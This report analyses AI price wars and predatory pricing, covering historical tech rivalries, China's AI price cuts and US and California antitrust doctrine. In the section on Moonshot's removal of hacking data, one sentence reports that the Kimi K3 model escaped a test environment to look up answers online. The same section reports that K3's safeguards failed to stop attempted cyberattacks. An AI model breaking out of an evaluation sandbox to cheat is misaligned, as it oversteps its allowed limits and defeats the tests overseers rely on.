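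Uber's fares have since risen considerably, and Wansley believes the company is now recovering its losses. The pandemic and inflation also raised fares, though Wansley says the increases began earlier. Most of Uber's losses came after Sidecar closed, while Uber was competing with Lyft and expanding abroad, so driving Sidecar out probably accounts for a small part of the total.

Wansley also described how investors can profit even if a company never recovers its losses. The venture capital firm Benchmark invested $12 million in Uber early on. When Uber listed its shares in 2019, that stake was worth $6.75 billion, although Uber was still losing money. Early investors only need to find buyers who believe the company will eventually raise its prices. The same incentive could lead investors in an AI start-up to fund a price war, but it doesn't apply to Alphabet or Meta, which would bear the losses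 themselves.

In China, Uber and its local rival, Didi, both paid drivers and passengers heavily to use their apps. Didi's investors included Alibaba, Tencent and Apple, and Tencent repeatedly blocked Uber's accounts on WeChat, China's main messaging app. Uber lost about $2 billion in two years before it gave up and sold its Chinese business to Didi in 2016.

Uber lost to Didi but received 17.7% of the combined company, which was valued at about $35 billion, making its share worth roughly $6 billion on paper. After winning this expensive price war, Didi reduced its subsidies and fares rose, which attracted another subsidised competitor, the food-delivery company Meituan. Meituan entered Shanghai in 2018 and claimed a third of the city's ride-hailing market within days, so Didi had to fight another price war.

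### Two companies that lasted

Spotify, the music streaming service, survived Apple's use of its control over the iPhone, but it never faced a real price war. Apple launched Apple Music in June 2015 at $9.99 a month, the same price as Spotify, with a three-month free trial. Apple had little room to charge less because record companies and other rights holders take around 70% of a streaming service's revenue.

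Apple's App Store put Spotify at a greater disadvantage. Apple charged a 30% commission on subscriptions sold through iPhone apps, so at $9.99 Spotify would have kept $6.99, about as much as it owed in royalties. Spotify charged iPhone users $12.99 instead. Apple's rules stopped Spotify from telling those users in the app that they could pay less on its website. In 2024 the European Commission fined Apple more than €1.8 billion over those rules.

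Spotify grew from 20 million paying subscribers in mid-2015 to 263 million at the end of 2024, its first profitable year. It worked on almost every device and, unlike Apple Music, had a free version with adverts. Apple raised its price to $10.99 in 2022, and Spotify followed in 2023.

Dropbox faced much harsher price competition. In March 2014, Google cut the monthly price of a terabyte of online storage from $49.99 to $9.99. Dropbox was then charging $9.99 a month for 100 gigabytes. Five months later, it raised that to a terabyte for the same price, which cut its price per gigabyte by 90%.

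Dropbox's revenue nevertheless rose from $604 million in 2015 to $1.1 billion in 2017. Most people with a terabyte plan presumably store far less than a terabyte, so matching Google's offer cost Dropbox much less than the advertised storage suggests. Dropbox also moved most of its data from Amazon's cloud to its own machines, which saved it about $75 million over two years. It made its first annual profit in 2021. Since then its growth has stalled and it has laid off many staff, but its yearly revenue is still about $2.5 billion.

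### Did low prices do the work?

Quidsi probably lost mainly because of its rival's low prices. The House report describes no exclusive contracts or technical obstacles, although the free Prime membership was a kind of bundle. Low prices alone may also have been enough to defeat Sidecar, if we set aside the alleged fake requests. Both companies sold something that customers could easily get elsewhere, and both depended on new investment while they were still losing money.

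Netscape and Slack lost customers mainly because the free product was already on the computer. The effects of a zero price and a default are hard to separate, since a product that comes with Windows has to be free or nearly so. But Microsoft threatened Apple even though its browser was free, which suggests that it considered price the weaker of the two.

Making a product the default can also fail to win users. In 2008 Microsoft began paying rebates to people who bought products through its search engine, which was also the usual default in Internet Explorer. Google still kept about two-thirds of American searches, and people who preferred its results were willing to change a setting. Microsoft ended the rebates in 2010.

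The difference may be partly due to who chooses the product. Spotify's listeners choose and pay for it themselves. At a large company, someone in IT or purchasing decides whether to pay for Slack when Teams is already in the budget, and that person may hardly use either. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, so Teams is a more worrying precedent for it than Apple Music. Anthropic's best protection is that the engineers who use its models can often show their managers how much a worse model would cost the company.

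Rich companies also benefited from their rivals' willingness to sell. Netscape, Quidsi and Slack all found buyers, and Uber sold its Chinese business for a profit on paper. Their shareholders mostly did well, but that is little comfort if we care about a company's independence.

### Forgotten subsidies

These cases are a biased sample. People remember Netscape because it was famous, the government sued Microsoft, and the lawsuit made Microsoft's emails public. When a large company subsidises a product for years and its rivals carry on as before, there is no lawsuit and people have little reason to remember it.

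The bias can be large. Suppose companies launch 100 subsidised products and 10 of them drive out a rival. If journalists and courts record eight of those 10 but only nine of the other 90, then eight of the 17 recorded products (47%) drove out a rival, compared with 10% of all the products launched.

Amazon's below-cost pricing of its Echo speakers is an example of a forgotten failure. The House report cites an estimate that the materials in one model cost $37.68, while Amazon sold it for $22 during a promotion. The chief executive of Sonos, a maker of more expensive speakers, told Congress that such prices hurt companies that have better products but can't sell them at a loss. Sonos is still in business, and Amazon's devices division reportedly lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021.

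The record also omits companies that subsidies prevented from starting. An investor who has watched Amazon undercut Quidsi, for example, may refuse to fund the next online diaper shop. It can also be easy to overlook companies that failed when a rival survived. Rdio, another streaming service, filed for bankruptcy five months after Apple Music launched, although it was already in financial trouble. Because the record is biased in both directions, we can use the seven cases to learn how a subsidy hurts a rival, but not how often it succeeds.

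### How AI differs from browsers

Chan and colleagues, economists at the consultancy Bates White, think Netscape closely resembles today's AI start-ups because in both cases a small company surprised a large one, which responded with a similar product, a lower price and much better distribution. But they identify differences in the cost of serving users, how many products people use at once, and the speed of innovation.

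When Netscape made Navigator free, it gave up revenue, but extra users cost it very little because another copy of a browser costs almost nothing. An AI developer that matched a free product would also have to pay for the computing power used in every answer. Chan and colleagues think this helps companies that can cross-subsidise or that own their chips and data centres.

Serving users also makes the subsidy more expensive for the richer company, a point to which Chan and colleagues give less weight. If a free assistant costs $1 a month per user to run, 500 million users cost $6 billion a year, about 60 times what Microsoft spent each year on developing Internet Explorer. Google can afford that for people who ask a few questions a day and see adverts. Giving away AI agents that write and test software for hours at a time would be much harder. On balance, serving costs make developers of consumer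 assistants more vulnerable but give some protection to developers whose business customers pay for heavy use.

Multi-homing, or using more than one competing product, should make it easier for several AI developers to survive. Most people in the 1990s used one browser because browsers all did the same thing, whereas someone today might use Claude for coding and ChatGPT for everyday questions. Chan and colleagues conclude that one company is less likely to take the whole market, and that defaults probably won't lock users in, because anyone can reach a rival's assistant through a browser.

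Multi-homing, or using several competing products, protects developers less among consumers than among businesses. Windows users could download Navigator too, but most eventually stopped bothering. Only one in five AI users has several AI apps, according to the evidence Chan and colleagues cite. A business that moves most of its work to a cheaper model may keep paying for the better one on difficult tasks.

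Rapid innovation makes it harder to profit from driving a rival out. Browser companies overtook one another through yearly releases, while AI developers can do so within months. Much of an AI developer's knowledge is also held by researchers who can leave. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it became one of OpenAI's main competitors within a few years. A company that drove out a rival through a long price war might face a new one, staffed by the old rival's researchers, before it had recovered its losses.

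Because researchers can change jobs easily, a rich company can also remove a rival more quickly by hiring its staff. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to pay the AI start-up Inflection $650 million, mainly to license its models, and hired most of its staff. Inflection continued to exist but stopped competing to build leading models.

The fast pace of AI development is dangerous for a developer that is short of money. Dropbox could cut its costs, accept slow growth and keep selling much the same product for years, but an AI developer that stopped paying for new models would be selling an outdated one within a year.

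## What did China's AI price war do to independent developers?

Two of China's six best-known AI start-ups gave up training leading models after prices collapsed in 2024. The other four, all of which had raised large sums from investors, were still competing in 2026. Their experience is the closest thing to a real test of whether cross-subsidised products drive out independent developers, because the start-ups sold models similar to those of Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent, which earn most of their money from shopping, advertising and games. Low prices hurt the start-ups, but probably less than the cost of training and the strength of free models did.

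### How prices fell

The cuts began on 6 May 2024, and DeepSeek and the start-up Zhipu cut their prices before most of the large platforms did, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War*. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, set a price of 0.8 yuan (11 cents) per million tokens on 15 May. Six days later, Alibaba cut the price of its Qwen-Long model from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan. Baidu responded four hours later by making two of its models free, according to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*. Tencent then made one model free and cut the prices of others by 50–88%.

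The companies kept charging for their best models. iFlytek, which specialises in speech technology, gave away its basic model but charged 21 yuan per million tokens for its top one, 42 times the new price of Qwen-Long. Fortune (2024) noted that Baidu still charged 59.90 yuan ($8.32) a month for its best chatbot.

The platforms had a reason to sell AI cheaply even if no start-up left the market. Growth in China's cloud market for businesses had slowed to 9.5% in the second half of 2023, according to Caixin Global (2024), and customers who came for cheap tokens might also rent servers. Alibaba's cloud revenue was 38% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *오픈AI발 가격 경쟁에 중국 LLM도 가세...상용화 역량이 성패 가른다* (2026). This is consistent with the subsidy paying for itself through other sales, although demand for AI might have raised cloud revenue even at higher prices.

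In February 2026 the platforms went further and paid people to use their assistants. Alibaba promised 3 billion yuan ($431 million) in free meals, drinks and other gifts to promote its Qwen app over the Lunar New Year, while Tencent promised 1 billion and Baidu 500 million (Reuters, *Alibaba to spend $431 million for Lunar New Year AI push*, 2026). Alibaba's holiday budget was more than four times Zhipu's 2025 revenue. Qwen reached over 130 million users (Caixin Global, 2026), so Alibaba spent about 23 yuan on each if it spent the full amount.

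Many of these users didn't stay. Ruwitch (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR that daily use had fallen back after the holiday. One delivery driver he met had accepted a free milk tea from Qwen and then gone back to ByteDance's Doubao, which already had 155 million weekly users in late 2025, according to Caixin Global. By March, the three most popular AI apps in China were Doubao, Qwen and DeepSeek, none of which came from the six start-ups.

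The prices software developers paid fell again that summer. The phone maker Xiaomi cut its prices by up to 99% in May, and in June Tencent's cloud business cut its prices for running DeepSeek's V4 models by up to 97.5%, according to *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026). Analysts quoted in *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) expected more cuts because models were becoming more alike and cheaper to run.

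### Who sold below cost?

DeepSeek's prices are among the lowest anywhere, but they seem far above its cost of serving customers. Zhou reports that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors the service should earn back the price of its machines in ten months. A machine that lasts five years would then earn six times its price, so if machines were the only cost, they would take up a sixth of revenue and leave a gross margin of 83%. The Information's sources put the actual margin at 82.9% for the first seven months of 2026.

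That margin leaves out training and salaries, so DeepSeek may still sell below long-run incremental cost. But start-ups that lost customers to DeepSeek lost them mostly because it could serve a good model very cheaply. DeepSeek also charges half price outside Beijing's working hours, which earns some income from machines that would otherwise be idle.

SiliconFlow, which has no rich parent company, is the clearest case of selling below cost. It sells tokens but doesn't develop leading models of its own. In 2025 it spent 1.24 yuan for every yuan of revenue, according to 经济参考报's *硅基流动背负亏损冲刺港股IPO* (2026), which examined its application to list in Hong Kong. It also spent 54 million yuan on vouchers for free tokens, almost as much as its revenue of 55 million. At the end of the year it had enough money for about 18 months. Its investors were paying for the losses, so a hosting company's prices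 can understate the cost of serving a model.

### What became of the six

| Start-up | Source of money or support | Direction by 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | Hong Kong listing, January 2026 | Leading models; private systems for government and business |
| MiniMax | Hong Kong listing, January 2026 | Leading models; consumers and customers abroad |
| Moonshot | $2 billion private round | Leading open-weight models |
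| StepFun | Over 20 billion yuan in two private rounds | Leading models; AI in phones and cars |
| Baichuan | Not disclosed here | Medical AI |
| 01.AI | Joint laboratory with Alibaba Cloud | Smaller models and AI agents for businesses |

01.AI gave the fullest explanation for stopping. Its founder, the venture capitalist Kai-Fu Lee, announced in January 2025 that the company would no longer pre-train the largest models. Pre-training is the first and usually most expensive stage of building a model. In an interview published by KrASIA as *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot*, he argued that the returns were diminishing and that only technology giants could afford to continue. In another interview, reposted by Longport, he added that a company shouldn't persist with pre-training once the resulting models are no better than open ones.

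Sources told Yicai that 01.AI and Alibaba Cloud had agreed a price for around 60 staff, but Kai-Fu Lee denied selling the pre-training team (Yicai Global's *Kai-Fu Lee Denies Report His 01.AI Startup Plans to Sell Pre-Training Team*). Instead, the companies set up a joint laboratory, and infrastructure engineers from 01.AI moved there. Either way, Alibaba Cloud, which had helped to cut prices, gained the use of a weakened rival's engineers.

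Baichuan moved most of its effort into medicine. DoNews' *阶跃星辰冲刺港股，起底第三股的底牌与悬念* (2026) describes Baichuan and 01.AI as having left the competition in general-purpose models, though Baichuan still develops medical ones. By July 2026, the last of founder Wang Xiaochuan's co-founders had left the company, according to TMTPost's *百川最后一位联创离职，王小川是如何掉队的*.

Zhipu and MiniMax went public while losing several times their revenue. Zhipu took in 724 million yuan in 2025 and made an adjusted loss of 3.18 billion, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu. MiniMax took in $79 million and lost $251 million. By 6 August, Zhipu's shares had risen 835% from their offer price and MiniMax's had risen 80%. These investors seem to have cared more about growth than about losses, whereas the long-purse theory predicts that investors will abandon a company after bad results.

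StepFun raised money from companies that could use its models. Its backers in May 2026 included the phone manufacturers Huaqin and Longcheer, the telecoms company ZTE and a Hong Kong government investment company, according to 凤凰网科技's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026). DoNews explains that this strategy is attractive because a developer buying tokens will switch to whoever is cheapest, while a phone maker that has built a model into its product will find it harder to leave.

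Moonshot, which had more than 10 billion yuan in cash after its latest funding round, also defended itself through licensing. Anyone can download its Kimi K3 model, but the licence restricts large cloud companies from selling access to it, Xinhua reported. Without that restriction, those companies could offer the model at a lower price than Moonshot does.

### How much was the price to blame?

All six start-ups faced the same price cuts, so the cuts alone can't explain why two gave up and four didn't, though the cuts could still have pushed out the weakest. In October 2024, five months after the price war began, KrASIA reported that two of the six, which it didn't name, had already scaled back pre-training. It attributed this to open models and high costs.

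Judging by its accounts, Zhipu's research costs were a bigger problem than its token prices. It kept 41% of its revenue after the direct costs of what it sold, so it was not selling below cost overall on that measure, but it spent 4.4 times its revenue on research and development. If it had doubled its prices in 2025 and kept every customer, it would still have lost about 2.5 billion yuan. To break even, it would have needed prices more than five times as high as they were. Alibaba cut Qwen-Long's price by a much larger factor than that, but customers would have used far fewer tokens at the old price.

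DeepSeek gives its models away, so its technical lead is harder to separate from price. Suppose a start-up spends 500 million yuan training a model, and customers can get an equally good open-weight model from a host that charges only for computing. The start-up can't charge a premium, so it can't recover any of the 500 million, even if Alibaba triples its prices. This is close to the reason Lee gave. Better results would have solved 01.AI's problem, but higher prices at the platforms probably wouldn't have.

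American export controls made chips scarce for everyone in China, which raised the cost of training and favoured developers with a good supply. Some of the survivors may have had better access to chips than Baichuan and 01.AI. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips. But the shortage doesn't explain the price cuts, since it should have pushed prices up.

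The field of Chinese model developers has become more crowded since March 2025, when Lee predicted that only DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance would remain as major players, as TechNode (2025) reported. Osawa reports in *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* that three large companies from other parts of the technology industry had begun building models by October 2026. More than two years of very low prices had not deterred them, so a platform that hoped to earn back its losses by raising prices later would have been disappointed. But the newcomers can draw on profits from other businesses, so their arrival is little evidence of whether a new independent developer could raise money.

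### Government money and the law on low prices

Chinese authorities did more to help start-ups fund their losses than to stop the price cuts. In June 2026 the Shanghai stock exchange clarified how AI companies with little revenue could list there (Shen, 2026, *Shanghai clarifies IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US*). State-backed investors also put money directly into AI companies.

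A start-up that relies on official support can survive a price war and still lose its next source of money for unrelated reasons. StepFun suspended its Hong Kong listing after China's anti-corruption watchdog announced on 24 November that it was investigating Chen Jining, the Shanghai party chief, who had championed the company. *Chinese AI Firms Halt Hong Kong IPO Plans* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the inquiry had put state-backed technology investments under scrutiny.

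China's Price Law has long banned companies from selling below cost to push out competitors or monopolise a market, with exceptions for goods such as fresh food. In 2025 the government stepped up a campaign against "involution", a popular term for competition so intense that it exhausts everyone and benefits nobody. That July, regulators proposed clearer criteria for identifying below-cost sales under the Price Law. A revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law took effect in October and forbids online platforms from making their merchants sell below cost.

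The revised law fits AI much less well than food delivery, where a platform can pressure restaurants into offering discounts. Alibaba can sell Qwen cheaply without forcing anyone else to cut prices. The Price Law is a closer match, but a regulator would have to show that the seller priced below cost and wanted to exclude rivals. DeepSeek could cite its 83% margin to dispute that it priced below cost. The campaign didn't prevent AI price cuts of up to 99% in 2026.

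### Moonshot's decision to remove hacking data

The six start-ups weren't known for unusually strong safety commitments, so their survival is weak evidence about what happens when a careful developer leaves the market. Zhipu and Alibaba have almost the same score in the Future of Life Institute's latest safety index, so little would change for safety if customers moved from one to the other.

Even during the price war, Moonshot made a new model less capable than it could have been for the sake of safety. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company didn't want a model that anyone could download to be better at hacking than the best existing models.

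*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot found that one of its models was getting better at hacking as a side effect of training. Moonshot traced the skill to security content in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both and kept ordinary coding tasks. Then it gave the model recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and counted how often the model could exploit one within three attempts to run code of its choice.

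The released version, which anyone can download, succeeded on 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. The released version also scored below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, an open model that succeeded on 85.7%, so Moonshot could reasonably say it wasn't giving hackers something new. But the earlier Kimi K3 had scored only 33.3%, and the cuts cancelled about a sixth of the improvement since then.

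Removing the data probably did Moonshot little commercial harm. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Most customers want a model that writes software and would barely notice that it had become worse at breaking into computer systems. Moonshot also had plenty of cash, and Zhou describes it as competing on performance more than on cost. A start-up with six months of money left might have kept the data.

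Outside pressure may have influenced the decision too. TechInformed reported that American and British government testers had found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks. In August, K3 drew criticism for escaping a test environment to look up answers online. A week before the new model came out, China proposed export controls on AI hacking tools. Moonshot must have chosen its training data before that proposal, but it could have seen tighter rules coming.

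## Would United States antitrust law stop it?

Federal antitrust law probably wouldn't stop a richer company from selling AI below cost. A developer that sued would have to show that the company could later charge monopoly prices, even though several strong competitors would remain to undercut it. A complaint under California's law on below-cost sales would have a better chance, because California doesn't require that proof. In either kind of case, the developer could run out of money before the case ended.

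### Why judges doubt predatory pricing

In 1975 Phillip Areeda and Donald Turner, law professors at Harvard, proposed that courts find a price illegal only if it is below marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. Companies rarely track marginal cost, so Areeda and Turner suggested using average variable cost instead. A company that sells below this level loses money on its extra sales and could drive out a rival as efficient as itself. At any higher price, an equally efficient rival can match it and still cover the cost of serving its customers.

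The developer in the earlier example spends $2 on computing for every million tokens, or $5.50 including training. At a price of $3, a rival with the same costs could keep its service running but could never pay for its next model. That price would still be lawful under the Areeda–Turner test.

In *Matsushita Electric Industrial Co., Ltd. v. Zenith Radio Corp.* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an alleged cross-subsidy much like the one people fear in AI. Two American television makers accused 21 Japanese companies and their American affiliates of keeping prices high in Japan and using the profits to sell at a loss in the United States for about 20 years. The justices voted 5–4 to overturn a decision that would have let the case go to trial. The majority reasoned that high profits in Japan might show that the companies could afford losses, but didn't give them a motive to lose money.

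The justices also noted that two American companies, RCA and Zenith, still had the largest shares of the market after two decades of alleged predation. They concluded that the plan probably didn't exist, citing McGee and others who held that such schemes are "rarely tried, and even more rarely successful". The Japanese companies' combined share did rise from a fifth or less to almost half during the 1970s, while the number of American manufacturers fell from 19 to 13, but either predation or ordinary competition could explain those changes.

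The current test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1993). Liggett, a struggling cigarette manufacturer with about 2% of the market, had begun selling unbranded cigarettes for roughly 30% less than the famous brands. Brown & Williamson followed in 1984 and undercut Liggett with rebates to wholesalers. Liggett alleged that its rival sold below average variable cost for 18 months to force up the price of unbranded cigarettes and so protect its profits on branded ones.

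A jury awarded Liggett $49.6 million. The trial judge tripled the award, as antitrust law provides, but then threw it out. The Supreme Court agreed with the judge. It accepted that a jury could find that Brown & Williamson had sold below cost and intended to harm competition, but it saw no evidence that the company could ever have raised the price of unbranded cigarettes above a competitive level.

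Since then, a plaintiff in federal court has had to prove that the defendant's price was below "an appropriate measure" of its costs and that the defendant was likely enough to recoup its losses, with interest. The justices reasoned that if the defendant can't recoup its losses, customers pay less. They also worried that judges would mistake honest price cuts for predatory ones. If that happened often, companies could use lawsuits to keep prices high.

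### Anthropic against Google

Suppose Google cuts Gemini's prices by 80%, and Anthropic sues under the Sherman Act, the main federal law against monopolies. Anthropic would first have to define the market that Google was trying to monopolise. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group wary of antitrust intervention, told the Justice Department that there is no single AI market and that some AI products compete with ordinary software. A judge might define the market as consumer chatbots, coding tools, models sold to businesses, or something broader.

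The obvious ways to define the market all seem to weaken a predation claim by Anthropic against Google. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) cites an estimate of business spending on models by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. Anthropic, the alleged victim, led with 40% of that spending at the end of 2025, followed by OpenAI with 27% and Google, the alleged predator, with 21%. Among American chatbots, Google had about 6% in December 2025 and OpenAI had 75%, according to figures in Barnett's *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (2026).

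Judges usually look for a share well above half before they call a company a monopolist. To prove attempted monopolisation, Anthropic would need to show a "dangerous probability" that Google would become a monopolist. If Anthropic left the market and its business customers split among the remaining suppliers in proportion to their sales, OpenAI would have 45% of the market and Google 35%, so Google would have paid for a price war that left it in second place. Even if all those customers chose Google, its share would be 61%, and it would still face OpenAI, Meta and the companies that host open-weight models.

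The complaint's biggest weakness is that other strong rivals would survive. Lewis LeClair, who represented Sidecar against Uber, told the FTC's 2024 workshop that the presence of another competitor always makes recoupment hard to show. Sidecar only had to explain why Lyft couldn't keep Uber's fares down. Anthropic would have to explain why several companies, some of them as rich as Google, couldn't keep Google's prices down.

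Anthropic might also fail to prove that the price was below cost. The Supreme Court has never chosen a measure of cost, because both sides in the cigarette case agreed on average variable cost. LeClair said that plaintiffs typically have to use that measure. If Google's serving costs are as low as Anthropic's, Google could cut its prices by 80% and still charge slightly more than those costs. The price war that could exhaust Anthropic's money in about three years might therefore be legal.

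A free assistant is easier to challenge, since a price of zero is below any measure of cost. Google would reply that advertising pays for it, and a judge might count that income. Meta, which has just begun selling models to businesses, could call its low prices an introductory offer. LeClair complained that a company that dominates one market can present itself as a harmless newcomer in another.

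Google could recoup its losses somewhat more easily than Brown & Williamson could have in cigarettes. Brown & Williamson had 11–12% of the market, so the U.S. Supreme Court calculated that the whole industry would have had to earn about $9 in excess profits for each $1 the company lost. Competitors would have received the other $8. With 35% of the market, Google would need the industry to earn about $2.86 for each $1 it lost. That is still difficult if customers can switch to an open-weight model whenever prices rise.

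Liggett sued under a different law, the Robinson-Patman Act, which requires only a "reasonable possibility" of harm to competition and covers markets with several large sellers. It would suit Anthropic better than the Sherman Act, but it applies only to "commodities", which courts interpret as physical goods, so it probably doesn't cover tokens.

### Protecting search

A developer could get around Google's small share of the AI market by arguing that Google gives Gemini away to protect its search business. In 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The developer could then argue that Google recoups its losses on Gemini by keeping search profits it would otherwise lose, without raising the price of AI.

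The justices doubted the Japanese television makers' alleged plan partly because the companies' profits at home had no apparent connection with what they could gain in America. Google's search profits, by contrast, depend on whether people start asking an AI assistant instead. Liggett also accused a rival of taking losses on one product to protect profits on another. The justices accepted that such a scheme could be illegal but still required evidence that the price of the cheap product would rise. The appeals court in the Microsoft case left open whether protecting another product's profits is enough.

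This argument would suit OpenAI better than Anthropic. Barnett notes that some commentators see ChatGPT as a threat to Google's lead in search. A model used to write software for banks replaces few searches.

Mehta's remedies in the search case, announced in September 2025, already cover AI to some extent. They forbid exclusive contracts for distributing the Gemini app and Google's search engine, browser and older voice assistant. Google can still pay a phone maker to install Gemini, but can't pay it to keep ChatGPT off the phone. The ruling sets no minimum price for Gemini, but it could help independent developers of consumer assistants more than a minimum price would, since Netscape and Slack suffered more from their rivals' distribution than from low prices alone.

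In 2024 the government also asked Mehta to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies. Anthropic objected that losing Google's investment would help its larger competitors, including OpenAI. The government dropped this request in March 2025 and asked instead that Google give notice of new AI investments. Barnett criticised even this, because it went well beyond the usual rules on reporting mergers. Anthropic's objection is understandable, but it would be awkward for the company to sue an investor it had told a court it needed.

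The government took almost five years to get a remedy in the search case, which it filed in October 2020. A judge can order a company to change its conduct before a trial, but only if the plaintiff seems likely to win.

### A $17 discount

A developer can also sue over bundling. Suppose a company sells an office suite for $30 a month and an AI assistant for $20, or both together for $33. A customer who already wants the suite pays $3 more for the assistant, which costs the company $8 to provide. A rival that sells only an assistant would have to charge $3 to match the offer.

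Whether this is legal depends on how a court compares the price with the cost. The table is based on an assumed cost of $10 a month to supply the suite itself.

| Approach | Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole bundle | $33 price, $18 cost | Above cost |
| PeaceHealth | $3 effective price for the AI, $8 cost | Below cost |
| LePage's | No comparison with cost | A jury could find the discount illegal |

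In LePage's, a 2003 case about sticky tape, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware ruled against 3M, whose rebates covered many products that its smaller rival didn't make. According to a law firm's article on the website Mondaq, a jury could, under the ruling, find a monopolist's bundle illegal just because a competitor couldn't offer the same range. A rival with an inefficient AI assistant could win such a case, even if the bundle's discount was small.

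The PeaceHealth case, decided by the appeals court for the western states in 2008, concerned hospitals in Lane County, Oregon. PeaceHealth gave insurers better prices if they used it for all their hospital care. Its only competitor, McKenzie-Willamette, couldn't make the same offer because it didn't provide the most specialised treatment. The judges thought the LePage's rule punished efficient companies. Willkie's *Bundled Discounts* (2008) explains that the judges instead subtracted the full discount from the price of the product in which the seller lacks market power, then compared the result with the cost of that product. In the software example, that means subtracting all $17 from the assistant's $20 price.

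A developer in this position wouldn't need to prove recoupment, according to *Exclusionary Bundled Discounts*, an article about the ruling. It would still need to show that the seller had a monopoly or was dangerously close to one. PeaceHealth had about 75% of the market for the basic hospital services that both sides provided, according to LexPlug's *Cascade Health Solutions v. PeaceHealth*. Neither Google nor Microsoft has close to that share of the AI market.

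The company could also make its bundle legal without helping its rival much. If it charged $38 for both products, the assistant's effective price would be $8, which equals the cost of serving it. An equally efficient rival could match that price but would have nothing left to pay for training. A developer that preferred the LePage's rule could try suing in Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, although the defendant might ask to move the case to a court in the West.

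If the company sold the suite only with the assistant included, there would be no separate price to calculate the discount from. The developer could then allege tying, the use of power over one product to make customers take another. The developer would have to prove that the company had power over office software. Barnett cites a 2022 survey that put Microsoft's share at 48% and Google's at 46%, which suggests that customers have a choice. Barnett also argues that rivals can respond with bundles of their own, as when Amazon made Anthropic's models available to its cloud customers. That helps Anthropic reach customers, but only through a company that also sells competing models.

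### If Google withheld computing

Google could also harm Anthropic by refusing to sell it more computing power, and American law would rarely prevent this. Slawson's *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* describes the test from a case against Facebook. A refusal breaks antitrust law only if the supplier has dealt with the rival before, still sells the same product to similar customers, and has given up profit for no conceivable reason except to harm the rival.

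Slawson thinks a plaintiff would win easily if a dominant supplier cut off competitors while it had spare computing capacity it could sell at a profit. During a chip shortage, though, Google could say it needed the chips for Gemini, and even a small improvement to Gemini might be reason enough.

Anthropic also benefits from the freedom to choose whom it supplies. Brookings reports that Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a coding start-up, when OpenAI was about to buy it, and later withdrew OpenAI's own access to Claude. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its models to build competing products. A rule that made Google supply Anthropic might also make Anthropic supply its competitors.

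### The newspaper war in San Francisco

California's Unfair Practices Act is much more favourable to a developer. It bans companies from selling a product below cost, or giving it away, "for the purpose of injuring competitors or destroying competition", as quoted in The UCL Practitioner's *New Unfair Practices Act decision* (2010). The ban could apply to a free assistant as well as cheap tokens.

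The leading case, the California Court of Appeal's *Bay Guardian v. New Times Media* (2010), involved a clear cross-subsidy. New Times, a newspaper chain, bought the SF Weekly in 1995 to compete with the Bay Guardian, San Francisco's leading free weekly. According to trial evidence, the chain's executive editor told staff that the SF Weekly should be "the only game in town" and that New Times had deep pockets. Sales staff knew they could sell advertising below cost and that the parent company would cover the losses, for many years if necessary.

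The Guardian's expert calculated that an inch of advertising cost the SF Weekly $21 in 2001 and $29 in 2007. The SF Weekly's average price per inch stayed between $17 and $20 over those years. The expert also reviewed more than 20,000 transactions and found that New Times's two local papers made 91% of their sales below cost. In about two-thirds of those cases, the Guardian either lost the customer or had to offer a discount.

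New Times replied that the strategy would have made no economic sense. Its economist testified that the SF Weekly couldn't control the market or keep competitors out, so it could never recover its losses. The SF Weekly's revenue from display advertising fell from $5.25 million in 2000 to $4.32 million in 2007, while the Guardian's fell from $7.84 million to $4.51 million. Both papers were losing advertising to websites such as Craigslist. New Times would probably have won the case in federal court with its economist's argument.

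The California court ruled that the state's law doesn't require recoupment. It upheld the verdict against New Times and the SF Weekly, but not against a third newspaper in the group. The jury had awarded $6.4 million in damages, which came to about $15.9 million after the law tripled part of it and interest was added. Mondaq's *California Continues to March to a Different Drummer* describes a judgment of $21 million. The two sides had settled before the ruling, so New Times may have paid neither amount. California's supreme court declined to review the decision that November, according to Crowell & Moring's *California's Predatory Pricing Law Differs From Federal Counterpart*.

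California also defines cost more strictly. Under the act, a price must cover fully allocated cost, which includes a share of the company's overheads, and a company can't excuse a loss on one sale by pointing to profits on others, according to a guide by the law firm Sheppard Mullin. A developer would argue that fully allocated cost includes a share of training costs. If the judge agreed, the $3 price in the earlier example would be well below the $5.50 cost, although it would pass the federal test.

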